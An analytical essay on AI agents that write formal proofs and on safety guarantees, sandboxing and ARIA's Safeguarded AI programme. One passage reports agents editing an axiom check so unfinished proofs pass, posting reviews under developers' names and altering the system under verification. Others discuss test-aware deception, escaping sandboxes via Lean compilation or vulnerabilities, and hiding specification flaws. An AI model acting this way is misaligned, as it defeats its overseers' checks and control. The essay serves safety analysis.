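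If the team with short sessions finishes as often, for a similar cost, then long-running agents are convenient but not necessary. If it keeps failing where a definition used in many files has to change, and the other team gets past those points, then planning does need a long horizon. If both teams stall, that would suggest that the existing projects relied on their occasional human messages for more of the planning than you would expect from how few there were. AutoformBot's tests came closest to this comparison, but they removed replanning altogether and didn't vary how long a planner could run.

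## What this autonomy means for proofs used as safety guarantees

Under the proposals for guaranteed safe AI, it shouldn't matter whether a proof comes from one agent that plans for weeks or from thousands of short sessions, because a small trusted program would check the proof and nobody would need to know how the prover worked. That check is a good reason to trust the proof, but it doesn't justify trusting the agent, which may have had a shell and an internet connection for several days.

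### Why an untrusted system may write the proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. For example, a verifier for Metamath needs only 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore demand a safety proof even from an AI system that they don't understand and that may not share their goals.

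Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this demand into machines. Each program would carry a proof that it meets its specification, as in the proof-carrying code George Necula proposed in the 1990s, and the hardware would not run a program without one. They would extend the rule to physical equipment, so that a DNA synthesizer wouldn't operate without a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such proofs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure, so that record is weaker evidence of a lower failure rate than Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. It would take about three million miles without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, and only if the roads stayed the same.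 A deceptive system might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts.

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research funding agency ARIA, Dalrymple gives an example from the board game Go. An amateur learned a trick that beat programs considered stronger than AlphaGo, which had defeated a former world champion. Games against ordinary opponents had not revealed the weakness, but a proof would cover every position the rules allow.

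### What the checker doesn't see

The argument protects whoever relies on the proof, but it doesn't restrain the system that writes it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. In their plan, neural networks would instead help discover algorithms, write programs and find proofs. The prover could then be one of the most capable systems in the plan and still have no safety proof of its own. If all powerful hardware ran only certified software, it couldn't run the prover unless someone could certify a weaker property, such as that the prover can output only a proof.

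This mattered less when a prover only took in a statement and returned text. A proof agent can also delete files, start programs and use any account that is logged in. In the MIP\* = RE project, an automatic session edited the axiom check so that unfinished proofs would pass, and agents posted reviews under their developers' names. During the xv6 work, an agent changed the operating system it was supposed to verify. In 2026, developers including Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases of AI agents acting outside their limits, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

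A proof can be valid even if the agent misbehaved while producing it. If an agent stole a password during a run and later delivered a correct proof, the kernel would still accept the proof.

### Permissions that a proof agent needs

The table lists the permissions proof agents commonly have, with the evidence on what agents lose when each one is removed or limited. The last four are the most doubtful, and nobody seems to have measured them with the same model and budget.

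| Permission | What the agent uses it for | Likely cost of limiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit project files | writing lemmas and proofs | essential, but a harness can lock parts of a file, as AlphaProof Nexus does |
| Run Lean | errors and open goals | high: Gemini solved 11 of 30 problems with Lean's errors and 6 without them |
| Search Mathlib and the project | finding the right lemma | modest in Requena and colleagues' tests |
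| Ask other language models | informal proofs and hints | high for Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved 11 of 12 Putnam problems with its informal prover and 4 without it |
| General shell | builds, scripts, version control | not measured separately |
| Open internet | papers and web search | not measured separately |
| Install packages | extra tools and libraries | not measured separately |
| Credentials | publishing code, paying for model calls | probably low, since the harness can hold them |

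Agents seem to need few tools to prove single theorems, since the plain loop in AlphaProof Nexus did well with one editing tool and Lean's error messages. Large projects don't necessarily need internet access, since RepoProver formalized a whole textbook without it.

Research is harder offline. Gauss and the agents that improved the bound on zeta zeros both looked up earlier papers. A local collection of papers would meet some of this need, but agents couldn't use it to find work that nobody thought to include. On benchmarks, open network access also lets agents copy published solutions, as some of Lwin's agents did.

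Agents in large projects need to merge changes and publish lemmas for each other, but they don't need passwords for this. The harness can accept a file, build it, merge it and return the result. It can also pass a question to another company's model without giving the agent general network access. This is somewhat slower because the agent has to wait for every step it can't do itself.

Permission to run Lean is the most awkward on the list, because agents can't work without it and a Lean file can run other code while it compiles. The `#eval` command that tested the sum of odd numbers in the earlier example can also read files or launch programs. So unless the harness compiles files in a sandbox, an agent that may only write and compile Lean has something close to shell access, even if developers have removed its shell tool.

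### Keeping the agent in a restricted environment

One way to address the worry is to run the agent in an isolated environment and let out only the proof. This suits mathematics unusually well because nobody has to read or use the proof itself. Once a checker outside the environment confirms that it proves a given theorem, other people need only the theorem. The agents wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a reader who wrote the statement learns from them only that it is true.

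An agent can influence people in more ways if they use anything it produces besides the proof. If agents write the definitions that a theorem uses, people have to read them. If an agent writes a verified program, people will run it, and the proof limits only the behaviour that the specification covers. An encryption program could have a correct proof that the recipient always recovers the message and still reveal the key to an eavesdropper, because the theorem doesn't cover secrecy. The checker also has to handle hostile input correctly. A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past two kernels in July 2026, so the final check should use a verified checker on a machine the agent has never accessed.

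The sandbox that confines an agent is also software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity, cites Anthropic's reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A general model that can write large proofs may also be able to find a vulnerability in its sandbox.

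The best evidence on proof agents in particular comes from Lwin's network filter, which blocked every attempt to reach public code-hosting sites while the agents still solved most of their tasks. But the agents seem to have made ordinary requests rather than attacked the filter, so the run doesn't show how well the filter would stop an agent that was trying to escape.

### Specialized provers and human specifications

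Another reply is to use provers that can do little besides prove theorems. AlphaProof only chooses tactics for a fixed goal, so there is almost nothing it could misuse. But provers that only write whole proofs do far worse than agents, and a specialized model that calls tools is itself an agent. A general agent could plan the work and leave the proofs to a specialist, as in Hilbert, but the general agent would still control the plan.

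People could do the planning instead, but the sphere-packing team's preparation for Gauss took nearly two years. An AI system that changes every few months would need its safety case much sooner than that.

The most common reply is that people should control the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the program must do, writing the program, and proving it correct. They would leave the specification to people, with AI helping to make sure it includes every desirable property. Dalrymple and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should ideally be set by collective deliberation.

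Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme on AI and formal proof, points out that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Even formal statements reviewed by experts turn out to contain errors. A safety specification also refers to a world model, and a useful model of a power grid or a hospital could be far longer than the definitions behind most theorems. If agents draft that model, their work becomes part of what people have to trust.

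Ammann proposes building tools that show people the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. These would help with honest mistakes but would be less effective against an agent trying to keep a flaw in the specification, because the agent could leave out the one case that exposes the flaw. The agent that looks for flaws should therefore at least not be the one that drafted the specification.

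Human control of the specification protects the meaning of the guarantee, but it has no effect on what happens during the run. A developer would also need a sandbox to protect everything outside it.

### Skeptics of guarantees for the physical world

Some skeptics think the prover is the wrong thing to worry about, because proofs apply to symbols and the dangers are in the world. Verifying a spacecraft's software can show that the program has no bugs of a certain kind, but not that the spacecraft will land. Engineers who design cars and bridges do use mathematical models, but they get estimates from them and not guarantees. The skeptics expect the same for AI, and they have several reasons:

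- To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, you would have to predict its effects on a human body over years, which is far beyond any existing simulation.
- A model also needs accurate data about the starting conditions, and for people and societies nobody has it.
- AI is getting much better at finding proofs, but the hard part is building the model, where there is less evidence that it helps.
- A proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine in front of you was built to that design.

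Critics of this view say that almost nobody needs the version of the proposal it rejects. A DNA synthesizer, for example, could come with a proof that it won't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, which requires a theorem about strings of letters rather than about human health. Tegmark and Omohundro also start with goals of this kind, such as a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition accepts an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty, and requires a world model that errs on the side of caution where it can't be exact.

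A short calculation shows how much such a bound depends on the model. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p if the world model is right, and suppose the model is wrong in some important way with probability q. Then

probability of harm ≤ p + q.

If p, the chance that the proof is wrong, is one in a million and q, the chance that the model is wrong, is one in a hundred, the limit on the total risk is about 1%. A better proof would hardly lower it, because nearly all of the risk comes from the model. Proof agents can make p as small as anyone likes, but q will still depend on people's knowledge of the world.

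The critics are right that narrow guarantees are possible and worth having. But a guarantee based on a list of known pathogens doesn't cover a new one, and the most alarming scenarios involve AI systems that do something nobody listed. The skeptics therefore have the better case against the broad claim that proofs could make advanced AI safe in general. Dalrymple himself wrote that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible. He hoped instead to use general AI to develop specifications for particular tasks, along with solutions that people could certify.

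Ammann also accepts part of the last objection. She writes that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question. One of her programme's goals is to let organizations share proofs without losing the connection between proof and system.

### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple in 2024. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Its history helps test the replies above, because ARIA planned to use several of them.

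In 2025, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organization for the machine-learning part, on condition that it also set new standards in governance and security. The organization would have adapted existing frontier models. According to a summary of the call by fundsforNGOs, it would have used "securely-boxed AI", which runs in a restricted environment, to train control systems that people could then verify against mathematical models.

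ARIA cancelled this part before choosing a winner. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says general models had exceeded his expectations for a year. He expected many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund to arrive without ARIA's help, and thought the agency would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. The programme put the £18 million into modelling and proof tools that any model can use. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models with these tools, because a trusted kernel is much harder to fool than a set of tests.

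ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems, such as energy networks and clinical trials, although existing projects continued. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, this was because progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only if dangerous systems can't run without one. Ammann, who became director in 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

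ARIA's programme now focuses on defences that work even if other people run AI without safeguards. In May 2026 it offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs, such as a verified version of SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and after six weeks of building, a separate team spends a week trying to break the result. ARIA added this step because a proof can't reveal an incomplete specification, an attack that nobody considered, or a false assumption about the hardware. It also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs.

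ARIA no longer requires a special kind of AI for this work. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, it invites teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". The reason is economic. According to the call for proposals, people needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel with 9,300 lines of code. Kaashoek, Zeldovich and their agents verified the somewhat smaller xv6 in 102 days, although the two theorems cover different things and the 102 days are calendar time, not person-time.

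According to the call, getting speed from AI doesn't require trusting it, because the kernel checks the proof. Ammann's plan, published the same month, is more cautious. It lists as an open question how much AI can help the programme, since that still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. Both positions can be true, because an untrustworthy agent can't get a false theorem past a sound kernel but can still propose a bad specification, waste a team's budget or misuse the computer it works on. A team that doesn't trust its agents therefore has to limit what they do and check more of their work by hand. The programme is monitoring whether alignment methods keep up with new models, and whether it should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

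By October 2026, ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software for containing AI agents. An isolation boundary is a far better subject for a proof than the agent behind it, because the boundary is small and people can state fairly precisely what it must prevent. Agents could write that proof, provided the first agents to do so work behind a boundary that people have checked in some other way.
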